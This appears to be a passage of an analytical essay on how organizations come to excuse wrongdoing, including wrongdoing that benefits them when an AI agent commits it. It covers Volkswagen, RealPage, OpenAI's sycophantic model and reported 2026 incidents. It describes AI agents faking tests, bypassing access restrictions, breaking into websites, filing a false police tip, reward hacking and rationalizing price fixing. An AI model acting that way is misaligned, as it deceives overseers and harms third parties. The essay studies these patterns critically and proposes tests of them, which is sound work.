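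### How a wrong becomes routine

*The Normalization of Corruption in Organizations* (Ashforth and Anand, 2003) describes three linked processes. In institutionalization, someone solves a particular problem by doing something wrong, and the organization repeats it until it becomes routine. After that, nobody has to decide to do wrong, so there is no obvious occasion to refuse. In rationalization, the group develops shared excuses, much like the neutralization techniques of individual offenders. In socialization, newcomers learn both the practice and the excuses, usually in small steps and from colleagues they want to get along with.

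The processes strengthen one another. A procedure that has run for a year is itself an excuse, because so many people have apparently accepted it, and every newcomer who goes along adds to their number. In the University of Arkansas' *Business As Usual*, an article about the model, Anand says that the behavior usually "creeps up on people" who never set out to be corrupt. According to *Business as usual*, an academic paper with the same title, rationalizations can also make corrupt acts seem justified to the people around the wrongdoers, which would include an engineer who only found out what the agent had done.

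In the refund case, the process might begin when the team's second contract also ends with one test that keeps failing. The lead again leaves the agent running overnight, and by the fourth contract the project plan includes the overnight run. When a junior programmer asks how the agent gets those tests to pass, a colleague says it "cleans up the edge cases". The junior learns the practice and how to describe it without anyone telling them to cheat.

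Some organizations start with wrongdoing rather than slide into it. Jenkins and Delbridge studied a company that had relied on lying since it was founded and whose employees accepted lying as part of the job. They argue that this kind of planned deception needs the three processes to fit together more closely than they do in studies of corruption.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a more innocent way that teams come to accept problems in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a book about the space shuttle that broke apart after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. Each time a shuttle returned safely, engineers and managers concluded that such damage was an acceptable risk, and they judged the next flight by the new standard. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

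According to Vaughan, the people at NASA mostly followed their own rules and did not think they were doing anything wrong. If so, they were not rationalizing, because they saw nothing to excuse. A team using a coding agent could drift in the same way if dozens of special-cased tests never led to a complaint. An outsider could not distinguish that team's silence from the silence of a team that knew the behavior was wrong.

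Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*, tested in the laboratory whether people overlook a gradual decline in someone's conduct more easily than a sudden one. Participants approved or rejected another person's estimates of how much money was in a jar. They accepted inflated estimates more often when the estimates rose gradually than when they jumped, partly because they failed to notice the gradual change.

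An AI agent's behavior can change gradually or suddenly. An agent that special-cases one test in the spring and five in the fall may never attract attention. But if a company replaces a model overnight and the new agent fakes forty tests at once, the team should notice. It might still do nothing, since people at Volkswagen noticed the cheating immediately and it went on for nine years.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

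Between 2009 and 2015 the Volkswagen group sold about 585,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that limited pollution properly only during official tests. In January 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty, and in its plea agreement with the Justice Department it accepted a statement of facts as true. The statement describes the actions of six senior employees, called Supervisors A to F, who all ranked below the management board.

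Despite Volkswagen's admission, those six people remained free to dispute the facts in their own cases. The statement also leaves out some of what the department and the company knew. It is still unusually good evidence, because Volkswagen admitted to serious crimes and promised not to contradict the details in public.

Selling diesel cars in America was an important goal for Volkswagen, and in 2006 its engineers were designing a new engine for that market. Their supervisors realized that they could not make one that both met stricter limits on nitrogen oxides and appealed to enough customers. Employees then wrote software to cheat the emissions test, borrowing the idea from Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi.

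American regulators test a car on rollers while it follows a published driving pattern. Volkswagen's software detected the pattern and ran the emissions controls fully. On the road, it cut them back, and the cars sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxide. The refund agent's special case works the same way.

Audi's cheating involved a larger engine that cleaned its exhaust with a liquid carried in a tank. Because the cars used less of the liquid on the road, Audi could fit a smaller tank, leave more room in the trunk and let drivers go longer between services.

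Employees raised the problem again and again, and each time supervisors kept the software.

| When | What employees did | What supervisors did |
|---|---|---|
| May 2006 | An engineer warned colleagues by email against using Audi's software in its current form. | Supervisor F authorized engineers to use the cheating software throughout 2006. |
| Fall 2006 | Lower-level engineers objected, with the support of their own supervisors. | Supervisor B decided to continue and told those present, in substance, not to get caught. |
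| October 2007 | Members of the emissions team argued over the project's direction at a contentious meeting. | Supervisor C let the project go ahead. |
| July 2012 | Engineers explained that the software was probably causing breakdowns. | Supervisors A and E each told them to destroy the document they had used to explain it. |
| By April 2013 | Some employees expressed concern about a plan to extend the software. | Supervisor A approved the extension. |

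In a May 2006 email, an engineer wrote that one function was "pure" cycle-beating, meaning that it served only to beat the test, and that in this form it could "absolutely not be used" for the American project. The watchdogs in Gino and Bazerman's study overlooked a slow change, but engineers at Volkswagen saw plainly what the software was for and said so.

After Supervisor B's decision, those engineers no longer had to answer personally for continuing to work on the software. They could point to a superior's order, which is a classic denial of responsibility. The statement of facts doesn't record whether any of them thought this way. It records objections, orders and concealment but hardly any excuses, so it is much better evidence of how the cheating became routine than of how people justified it to themselves.

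By 2012 Volkswagen's engineers were maintaining the software as a routine task. Some cars were breaking down, and the engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. After the July meetings the engineers improved the cheating. Cars now started in road mode and switched to test mode only when they detected a test, partly by checking whether anyone was turning the steering wheel, since nobody steers during a test on rollers. Volkswagen added the feature to customers' cars during maintenance visits, and employees told the owners that the update was meant to improve the cars.

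The employees who had doubts in 2012 and 2013 were worried specifically about the steering-wheel check. Once a practice has become normal, one would expect people to object to what is new about it, because the rest has been in use for years.

Supervisor A is the closest thing to a newcomer in the statement. He joined Volkswagen in October 2011, met in July 2012 with the engineers who explained the software, and approved the steering-wheel check the next spring. His case differs from the usual picture of socialization, in which veterans teach juniors, because the engineers explained the practice to a new boss who had far more power than they did to end it.

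In March 2014 Volkswagen employees learned that researchers at West Virginia University had road-tested some of the cars and found emissions up to about 40 times the limit. Supervisors A, D and E, among others, decided to hide the software from regulators while appearing to cooperate. Employees gave California's regulator false explanations, such as driving patterns and technical problems, and offered repairs without revealing the cause. One presentation to Supervisor E gave the possible fines per car if regulators discovered the software.

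On August 18, 2015, supervisors approved a script that would have kept the cheating secret at the next day's meeting with the regulator. An employee ignored the script and explained that some cars treated emissions differently on rollers than on the road. Two weeks later, Supervisor D formally admitted the cheating but gave the false impression that he had not known about it before.

A company lawyer told engineers that an order to preserve documents was coming and that they should "check" what they had. Several took this as a suggestion to delete the documents, and about 40 employees of Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of files. According to the statement of facts, those who took part wanted to protect both the company and themselves from the legal consequences.

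Volkswagen at first continued to deny part of the cheating. On November 2, 2015, it announced that its larger engines contained no software that altered emissions "in a forbidden manner", but 17 days later Audi representatives conceded that at least one function in those engines met the American legal definition of a defeat device. A judge accepted Volkswagen's guilty plea in 2017. The Justice Department lists three convictions, which include conspiracy to defraud the United States and obstruction of justice. The company agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, and the department also charged six individuals.

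Like the refund team, the engineers and supervisors who joined Volkswagen's project later had not devised the trick their software used. Each group could keep using the trick, or tell the people being deceived and lose the gain.

### Developers of health-care AI

No public record describes an AI team in as much detail as the Volkswagen statement. But Nichol and colleagues interviewed 40 developers of predictive software for health care, and the interviews show how such developers talk about harm. Nobody had accused these developers or their employers of wrongdoing.

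About 70% of them made at least one statement that showed moral engagement. One said that if the software wrongly flagged someone for a punishing treatment, part of the blame would "lay on our shoulders". Another described setting the threshold at which software rejects an insurance claim. The developer said clients don't really understand that choice, so it is up to the data scientist, who in this case would rather see claims paid than denied.

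A third developer's group had steered colleagues who were building a model away from predicting costs, which can lead to irrelevant or slightly harmful predictions. But few developers described doing anything to prevent harm, and many of the engaged statements showed only that the speaker was aware of a moral issue. Nichol and colleagues suggest that the developers may not have known how to prevent harm, or may have felt that they had no say.

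Other developers distanced themselves from harm. Besides pointing to the clinician, to misuse or to the faults of current medicine, they used five other arguments:

- **The risk is no different elsewhere.** One said that a thief who steals someone's identity can do far more damage than a person who reveals most medical conditions.
- **The benefits justify it.** One acknowledged "really terrible uses of machine learning" but wanted to keep doing it because it had so much to offer medicine.
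- **Other kinds of AI are the problem.** One thought that bias was more of a concern for medical devices than for software that supports clinical decisions.
- **It isn't my job.** One said that they were not a health economist and had not tried to optimize for such things.
- **Regulation prevents harm.** One had raised a worry with colleagues, who talked about it and felt comfortable going ahead because federal law already prohibited the harm.

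The last of these comes closest to a shared excuse in Ashforth and Anand's sense. Someone objected, the group discussed it, and everyone came away with the same reason to continue. The reason may have been a good one, since the law might have prevented the harm. But a person can care about harm and still accept a reason that makes it someone else's concern. Nichol and colleagues also quote the same developer as morally engaged, for saying that they would probably not work at the company if they thought its products did not benefit patients.

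Each developer was interviewed once, in private, so the study can't show whether excuses spread between colleagues. It also can't show whether the developers who made excuses behaved any worse. Just over half of those contacted took part, and people who agree to talk about their work for an hour may be more thoughtful than those who don't.

*Excuses, excuses*, which draws on earlier interview studies, concludes that developers see themselves as responsible for more than their narrow role but lack a strong professional community that could examine their choices. If so, a developer who is uneasy about a profitable model may have nobody to ask except colleagues who also profit from it.

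### A model that flattered its users

OpenAI has said that it once released a model despite testers' unease. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that turned out to be sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

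OpenAI trains such a model partly by having it write responses, rating them with several reward signals, and making highly rated responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, though each had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the company did not require models to pass a test for it before release.

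OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold the update back based only on the testers' impressions. It launched the update "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and later described this as "the wrong call". By the Sunday after the release, staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's background instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

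All of this is the company's own account, which no court has examined. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* argues that the events indicate a premature release. It also quotes OpenAI's head of model behavior, Joanne Jang, who said that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used feedback from users. In these statements, neither OpenAI nor Jang blames the model or denies that the behavior mattered. OpenAI does not say who made the decision or whether anyone argued against it.

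OpenAI's decision to release the model could have been an honest mistake. Two kinds of measurement favored the release, and the only evidence against it was a vague impression. A company that held back every model that felt slightly off to someone might release very few. A flattering model that people enjoy using benefits its developer, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it ignored its experts because of revenue or competition, though public statements are poor evidence of private motives.

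OpenAI says that it had mostly used its evaluations of hallucination and deception to track progress, and that they did not directly block a launch. Someone who wanted to release a model with either problem therefore didn't have to justify it. Favorable numbers counted automatically, while testers who felt that something was wrong had to argue for it. Vaughan found something similar at NASA, where staff could follow every procedure and still accept a growing danger.

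OpenAI promised to change this by treating behavior problems such as deception as reasons to stop a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgment and the numbers look good. A manager who wants to launch anyway would then have to explain why the testers are wrong, which is harder than not mentioning their concerns.

### Software that recommended rents

RealPage, a Texas company, makes software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the Justice Department and eight states sued it, alleging that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential information about their rents and leases, which its software used to recommend prices to all of them. According to the complaint, this allowed landlords who should have been competing for tenants to align their rents without talking to each other.

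According to the complaint, a RealPage executive said internally that there was "greater good in everybody succeeding" than in competing in a way that held the whole industry down. If the executive meant what the department suggests, the remark is a moral justification of the kind Bandura described.

A landlord said they had always liked the product because it used other subscribers' proprietary data, and added, "That's classic price fixing". The quotation breaks off there, so the landlord might have been joking, complaining or explaining why the product was good. The department also chose the excerpt to support its case. On its face, though, it shows that at least one customer saw how the software might look to an antitrust lawyer.

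The complaint against RealPage, published in the Federal Register (2025), also alleges that two of the company's products made it easy to accept a recommended price and harder and slower to decline one. It describes a feature that accepted recommendations automatically, and pricing advisers who monitored whether landlords complied.

If these allegations are true, the vendor supplied much of what Ashforth and Anand expected an organization to develop for itself. A landlord who bought the software got a ready-made routine that a new leasing employee could learn without hearing any excuse for it. Many people accept whatever takes no effort, as in Grossman's experiment, and a tired employee with forty apartments to price probably would too.

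In November 2025, RealPage settled with the Justice Department, agreeing that its software would stop using competitors' confidential information to recommend rents and could learn from that information only once it was at least a year old. The company also agreed to remove or redesign features that limited price cuts and to accept a court-appointed monitor. RealPage's lawyer, Stephen Weissman, said "we deny any wrongdoing" and that the company settled to avoid protracted litigation, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) states that there was no trial and that the agreement is not an admission. A July filing by the Justice Department (2026) refers to the judgment as entered.

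Renters had filed their own lawsuits against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that, according to a filing of October 15, 2026, a federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements of these claims. The official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, gives the total as $359,925,000 and states that the settling defendants deny all wrongdoing and that the court has not decided who is right.

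Other cases continue. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that in September 2026 a group of states asked a North Carolina court to reject RealPage's argument that the federal settlement had made their claims moot. Landlords have been settling separately. MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026) describes LivCor's $7 million agreement with nine states, and Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case* reports agreements with the District of Columbia.

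After four years of litigation and hundreds of millions of dollars, these settlements have left open whether the software or its users broke the law. That makes RealPage a weak example of people going along with a known wrong. Many landlords may sincerely have believed that a product sold openly across the country was legal. For the same reason, the case shows how hard it can be to tell rationalization from disagreement. A landlord's thought that "everybody uses it, so it must be legal" could be either sensible reasoning from limited knowledge or the same excuse Benson's antitrust offenders made.

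### A disclosure with little to gain

In all of these cases, the software's behavior could benefit the people responsible for it. Comparing them with AI misbehavior that benefited nobody helps show how much the benefit matters.

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

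In July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. According to Fortune, it took two months for anyone to detect and report the incident, and the police called this delay "unacceptable".

No member of staff seems to have gained anything from a false murder tip. Anthropic may have disclosed it to earn credit for openness, or to announce the problem before someone else did, but its statement isn't enough to tell. The disclosure fits the idea that people report an AI's misbehavior more readily when they don't profit from it. One case is very little evidence, though, and a company that cares about its reputation always has some reason to keep quiet.

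The delay is more instructive because it suggests that profit isn't the only reason for silence. The misbehavior benefited nobody, yet it took two months to come out. For part of that time, evidently nobody knew about the tip, so nobody needed an excuse for not reporting it. A similar delay at a company that did profit could easily look like a cover-up. We know Volkswagen concealed its misconduct because the company admitted that supervisors had approved a script and that employees had deleted files, not because the misconduct took so long to come out.

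Anthropic's description of the impact as minimal is similarly hard to judge. It has the form of a denial of injury, but it may also be accurate, at least for a tip that ended up as spam. Judging whether a company is minimizing harm requires looking at the harm as well as the wording, and the police, as the recipients, took the matter more seriously than Anthropic's summary suggests.

Getting around restrictions could also be profitable in other work, because an agent that finds a way past a login page or a usage limit will finish more jobs than one that stops and asks. Anthropic's staff saw this behavior in tests and internal use, where it mostly caused embarrassment. An operator whose agent does the same on a paid contract may see only that the job was finished.

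## When will developers and operators excuse an AI's harmful action?

When an agent bypasses a login page while working on a paid contract, its operator has a finished job, a ready excuse and little reason to look closer. The same features recur in the experiments on cheating and in companies such as Volkswagen, so they can help predict how developers and operators will respond to an AI's harmful action.

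### Ten predictions

Nobody has tested these predictions on paid staff whose AI cheated for their benefit, so the table grades each prediction by the support it has from other settings. "Tested with AI" means researchers studied people using or judging an AI. "Tested only with humans" means the studies involved no AI. "Inferred" means the prediction rests on offenders' accounts, company histories or reasoning alone.

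| Going along should be | Support | A result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| More likely when the gain is direct and shared | Tested with AI for direct gain, only with humans for shared gain | Teams with a bonus for passing tests report faked ones as often as teams on fixed pay. |
| More likely when the instruction was a vague goal | Tested with AI, but only for inviting the wrong, not for staying silent later | People who typed "whatever it takes" report the cheating as often as people who spelled out a method. |
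| More likely when the rule is unclear | Inferred | A contract that bans special-casing by name leads to no more reports than one that never mentions it. |
| More likely when victims are distant or numerous | Inferred | Staff report a fault that costs a thousand strangers a dollar each as often as one that costs a single client $1,000. |
| More likely when the AI offers a reason | Tested with AI, in imagined cases | Staff who read the agent's justification report as often as staff who see only its code. |
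| More likely when colleagues accept the practice | Tested with AI, in a survey of students | Newcomers report as often on teams that have special-cased tests for years as on teams that never have. |
| More likely when checking is optional | Tested only with humans | Staff who must open every changed file report no more faked tests than staff who may. |
| Less likely when a victim is identifiable | Inferred | A complaint from a named customer doesn't make staff more likely to speak up. |
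| Less likely when the AI flags the wrong | Tested with AI, in imagined cases | Staff whose agent admits to faking a test tell the client no more often than staff whose agent says nothing. |
| Less likely when a named person must sign | Inferred | Signed deliveries hide as many faked tests as unsigned ones. |

The refund project meets nearly all of the first seven conditions. When conditions occur together like this, researchers can't tell from company records which of them matters. They would have to vary one condition at a time, for instance by giving two teams the same agent and the same faked test but requiring only one team to read the changes.

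The prediction about optional checking seems the most likely to hold, because it is based on thousands of decisions in many countries. The prediction about signatures is the least certain, because although a signature gives the client someone to blame, a person who signs forty deliveries a week may stop reading them.

### When the AI supplies the reason or the warning

When Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins in July 2026, it called them closer to operational failures. It said the models seemed to have believed the real targets were part of a simulation, as they had repeatedly stated in their reasoning. More than a month later, Anthropic withdrew that explanation after finding that the models tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real. When researchers reran part of one episode with stronger hints that it was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 mostly continued attacking. Anthropic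 conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

The first explanation was also more favorable to Anthropic, since a wrong network setting is easier to fix than a reckless model. It may still have been an honest mistake, since Anthropic says it was trying to disclose the incidents quickly, and it corrected itself in public. But the model's stated reason ended up in Anthropic's official account. One type of monitor that Anthropic tested would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the same reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real.

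Models can also rationalize profitable wrongdoing. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 rationalized fixing prices in a business simulation after describing the practice as unethical. An operator who read that reasoning could use it as a ready-made excuse.

Warnings may do less good in practice than the experiment with Delphi suggests. Anthropic trains its models partly on practice tasks called environments, some of which have flaws that reward cheating. Automated monitors flag suspicious environments for human review. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that reviewers sometimes dismissed these flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training longer than they should have been. The company does not say why, but by spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than it could vet them, so overwork could explain the dismissals as well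 as a tendency to excuse cheating could. Reviewers might also find a confession from the agent that cheated harder to dismiss than a monitor's flag.

### A simple model

The predictions fit into a formula for how strongly an employee feels drawn to go along:

net pull = G − pS − m(1 − e)

G is what the employee gains. S is the sanction and p is the chance of being held responsible, so pS is the expected punishment. Going along without an excuse causes moral discomfort m, and an excuse removes a share e of that discomfort. The employee goes along if the result is positive.

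Direct gain raises G, and mandatory checks and signatures raise p. Vague goals, unclear rules, tolerant colleagues and an AI's justification raise e. An identifiable victim raises m.

Suppose the engineer on the refund project had considered faking the clock-change test by hand. In this invented example, the gain is 10, the sanction is 40, the chance of being held responsible is 10% and the discomfort is 12. With no excuse, the pull is 10 − 4 − 12 = −6, and the engineer doesn't do it. When the agent fakes the test instead, the engineer can say that nobody told it to. If this excuse removes 60% of the discomfort, the pull becomes positive, at 10 − 4 − 4.8 = 1.2.

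| Situation | Calculation | Net pull |
|---|---|---|
| No excuse (e = 0) | 10 − 4 − 12 | −6 |
| Good excuse (e = 0.6) | 10 − 4 − 4.8 | +1.2 |
| Good excuse, but p doubles to 0.2 | 10 − 8 − 4.8 | −2.8 |
| Weaker excuse (e = 0.3) | 10 − 4 − 8.4 | −2.4 |

The bonus and the sanction are the same in the first two rows, so the excuse alone changes the decision, and it must remove more than half of the discomfort to do so. Either remedy in the last two rows makes the engineer speak up again, but raising p from 10% to just over 13% would be enough. The client could do that by telling the team that it will run some tests of its own.

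The excuse may also weaken by itself. If an engineer realizes that it doesn't cover the silence, e may fall from 0.6 to 0.3.

None of this helps if the bonus is large enough. If G is 20, the pull is +4 without any excuse, and it stays positive even if the client doubles p and the engineer's excuse is weak. With the other numbers unchanged, a good excuse changes the decision only when the gain is between 8.8 and 16. The engineer speaks up if the gain is smaller and keeps quiet if it is larger, with or without an excuse. Researchers could test this by offering small, medium and large bonuses. The model would be wrong if an excuse made as much difference with small and large bonuses as with medium ones.

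The model is also too simple, because its variables affect one another. Because of self-interest bias, a bigger bonus probably raises e as well as G. Conscientious people have a higher m, and an engineer with an m of 20 would need an excuse that removes more than 70% of the discomfort. But if the finding about people who score high on Moral Self holds up, conscientious people may also be better at finding such an excuse. The formula has no separate term for what people can lose by speaking up, so G has to include the job or friendships they protect by staying silent.

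### A bug to fix later, or the vendor's fault

Finding faults in a model is part of a developer's job, and this gives developers an excuse that few other workers have. A developer who sees a coding agent special-case a test can call it an interesting finding, log it and plan a fix for the next version. This is often the right response, but it becomes an excuse when the company keeps selling the current version without telling customers about the fault.

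OpenAI's handling of its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, shows how hard it is to tell the two apart. According to OpenAI's technical report, in late May 2026 an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security alert led responders to similar activity during a hacking evaluation, and on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required. Two weeks later, agents working on the same evaluation broke into Hugging Face.

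OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the leaders who handled another alert on July 5 didn't know about the message board that the other team had seen in May. They couldn't have excused something they didn't know about, so at least some of OpenAI's inaction was probably not a case of going along with AI misbehavior.

The on-call staff are harder to judge because the technical report gives no reason for their advice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the report contains essentially no reasoning by OpenAI's employees, so outsiders can't tell whether the staff were making excuses or an honest mistake. The staff may simply have thought that agents probing a network during a hacking test were doing their job.

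OpenAI also gained nothing from the break-in itself. The agents were looking for answers to the evaluation, but OpenAI found that this did not improve their scores. A developer in such a case can gain time by not having to stop. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes two employees who had warned executives months before the break-in. According to an extract in Marcus (2026), *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, they wrote in emails that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time.

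If the report is accurate, the executives were claiming necessity before any break-in had happened. This suggests that developers will go along with misbehavior more often as a release date approaches, and that they will fix flaws that lower a model's test scores sooner than equally serious flaws that raise them. Both predictions are inferences. A company could check the second fairly easily in its own bug tracker, and the prediction would be wrong if both kinds of flaw wait equally long to be fixed.

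Operators can say that they bought a defective product and that the vendor should have fixed it, though they can't easily call a faked test a research finding. Blaming the vendor can change two terms in the formula, because it reduces the operator's discomfort and, if the client accepts the excuse, the chance of being held responsible. If p falls from 0.1 to 0.05, the pull in the refund case rises from 1.2 to 3.2. A developer who logs the cheating as a finding gets less protection, because the log proves that the developer knew.

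A vendor that openly describes its model's flaws may unintentionally strengthen this excuse, since its customers can then point to a "known issue". But the disclosure also makes it harder for them to claim surprise. To find out which effect is larger, researchers could give some operators a vendor's warning about special-casing and see whether those operators tell their clients about a faked test more or less often than operators who didn't get the warning.

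Operators are also closer than developers to the people they might harm, so a complaint from a named customer should influence operators more. If it influences both equally, developers' distance from victims matters less than the interviews with offenders suggest.

Developers can also blame another company when their work involves it. Anthropic writes in a post that its internal security played no part in the July incidents, which took place in an outside partner's test environment. Anthropic admits in the same post that its own monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

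### Are AI staff different?

The predictions come mostly from studies of students, volunteers and convicted offenders, and AI staff may be different. Leading AI companies recruit people who worry about safety, and some of those people have given up a great deal to voice their concerns. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years there. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that 100 million people saw Coxon's posts warning about the technology. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* says Coxon resigned two months before the stock options would have vested.

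Colleagues who still had something to lose agreed with Coxon in public. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies backed a petition about pacing AI development. Researchers and employees told Curi they had helped push OpenAI from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers.

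Companies have also sometimes made sacrifices to correct an AI's misbehavior. In February 2026, Anthropic threw away three days of training on one model after seeing signs of reward hacking. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and put those back only after fixing them. Because reward hacking tends to make a model's results look better, Anthropic gave up flattering results as well as time.

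This is real evidence against the simple view that people who profit stay silent, but it fits the model reasonably well. Coxon was protesting something that, in Coxon's view, endangered everyone, so the discomfort was enormous and no ordinary excuse would have removed much of it. A faked test about a parcel on the night the clocks change causes far less discomfort. An excuse is most likely to change the decision when the wrong is small and profitable, so a person could resign over the fate of humanity and still ship the refund program.

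Curi explains that the dissenters also have enormous leverage over their employers, because top researchers are so scarce that their pay packages have reached hundreds of millions of dollars. An ordinary engineer at a contractor has no such leverage, and even at OpenAI it has limits. In October the company fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Signing a petition with a thousand colleagues, and in Anthropic's case some of its senior leaders, is also much less lonely than reporting AI misbehavior that earns your own team a bonus.

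Other researchers and employees say they fear that executives will choose profits over safety, according to Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company may slow down or hold back even when this costs it money, and an OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. The sources are anonymous and were predicting what others would do, so their statements are better evidence of distrust than of misconduct.

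Professional norms don't seem to be enough by themselves. Engineers at Volkswagen objected to the cheating software and then kept working on it. A company that fears a scandal can prevent the misbehavior or hide it. The objection that AI developers care more about safety hardly applies to most operators, since a delivery company's contractor doesn't hire programmers for their views on AI safety. A fair test would give AI developers and other software engineers the same profitable, faked result. If the developers reported it far more often, even with a bonus at stake, the objection would hold for them.

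### When letting it pass is reasonable

Nobody could investigate every odd thing an AI does. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of cases of problematic behavior, most of which had caused no known harm in the real world. In some of the tests, the companies were deliberately trying to make the models misbehave. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for break-ins like those it had disclosed in July, and its software passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for closer review. Staff who let most odd behavior pass are doing triage, and a theory under which they were all rationalizing would be useless.

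Triage and excuse-making can produce the same decision, but they should leave different records. Someone doing triage can write down the rule before knowing who gains, apply it to inconvenient cases as well as convenient ones, and reopen a case when new facts turn up. The June 27 advice might pass the first two tests. It is less clear whether anyone at OpenAI revisited it after the July 5 alert, which came before the break-in.

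"No known harm" is also a weaker reason than it sounds, because small faults can add up. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. A reviewer could have correctly judged any one of those 80 flaws to be trivial and still have contributed to a dangerous model by dismissing it.

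Mills also reports that some people at OpenAI regard the Hugging Face incident as a one-off, because the testing was unusual and controls have since improved. They may be right, but this is also the most comfortable view for a company that wants to resume work. A company could check whether a team is doing triage or making excuses by giving a sample of the incidents it dismissed to reviewers who have no stake in the release. If the reviewers dismiss about the same ones, the team was doing triage, but if they disagree mainly about incidents that would have delayed the product, it was probably making excuses.

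## Do whistleblower channels work, and would they catch AI misbehavior that pays?

Reviewers with no stake in a release can recheck only the incidents that somebody wrote down. If the engineer closes the refund program's file and says nothing, the faked test won't be recorded, and the client may never find out unless someone else on the team speaks up. A whistleblower channel gives people a way to report misbehavior, inside or outside the organization. Lawmakers and companies try to encourage reports by protecting whistleblowers from retaliation, running hotlines and paying for tips.

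### Who exposes fraud

Most of the research concerns financial fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied all reported fraud cases in large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to see who exposed them. Employees, journalists and industry regulators exposed much of the fraud. Investors, auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, did not reliably detect it.

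In a 2007 draft, Dyck and colleagues credited employees with uncovering 19% of the fraud cases they studied, industry regulators with 16% and the media with 14%. People with an explicit duty to look for fraud found only 35% of the cases before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules on company accounts, and slightly more than half afterward. These figures cover only frauds that came out, so they don't measure how often employees knew about a fraud and kept quiet.

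Dyck and colleagues concluded in a 2009 version of their paper that people were significantly more likely to blow the whistle if they had access to information or could earn a reward. Access probably matters more when an AI agent does the cheating. Auditors and journalists can read a company's accounts, but hardly anyone outside the contractor's team will open the refund program.

Employees have the access needed to blow the whistle, but Business Ethics (2010) quotes the researchers' conclusion that they "seem to lose from whistle blowing". In the published article, 82% of the employees whose names were known said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly.

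### Protection from retaliation

If the fear of losing a job keeps people quiet, more of them should speak up when losing it costs them less. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) tested this with unemployment benefits, which American states change at different times and for reasons largely unrelated to any one workplace. When benefits rose, more workers complained about their employers to the federal workplace safety agency.

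This is fairly good evidence that the harm from retaliation affects whether workers report problems, because the workers did not set their own benefits. But an unsafe machine threatens the person who reports it, while a faked test threatens strangers and helps the person who would have to report it. Reducing the harm from retaliation might not be enough to make that person speak up.

Reports also seem to change companies. *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness* (Wilde, 2017) used complaints from employees who said their companies had punished them for speaking up. For at least two years after the complaints, these companies had fewer accounting irregularities and avoided tax less aggressively than similar companies. Some of the improvement might have happened anyway, since employees are most likely to complain when a company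 is at its worst.

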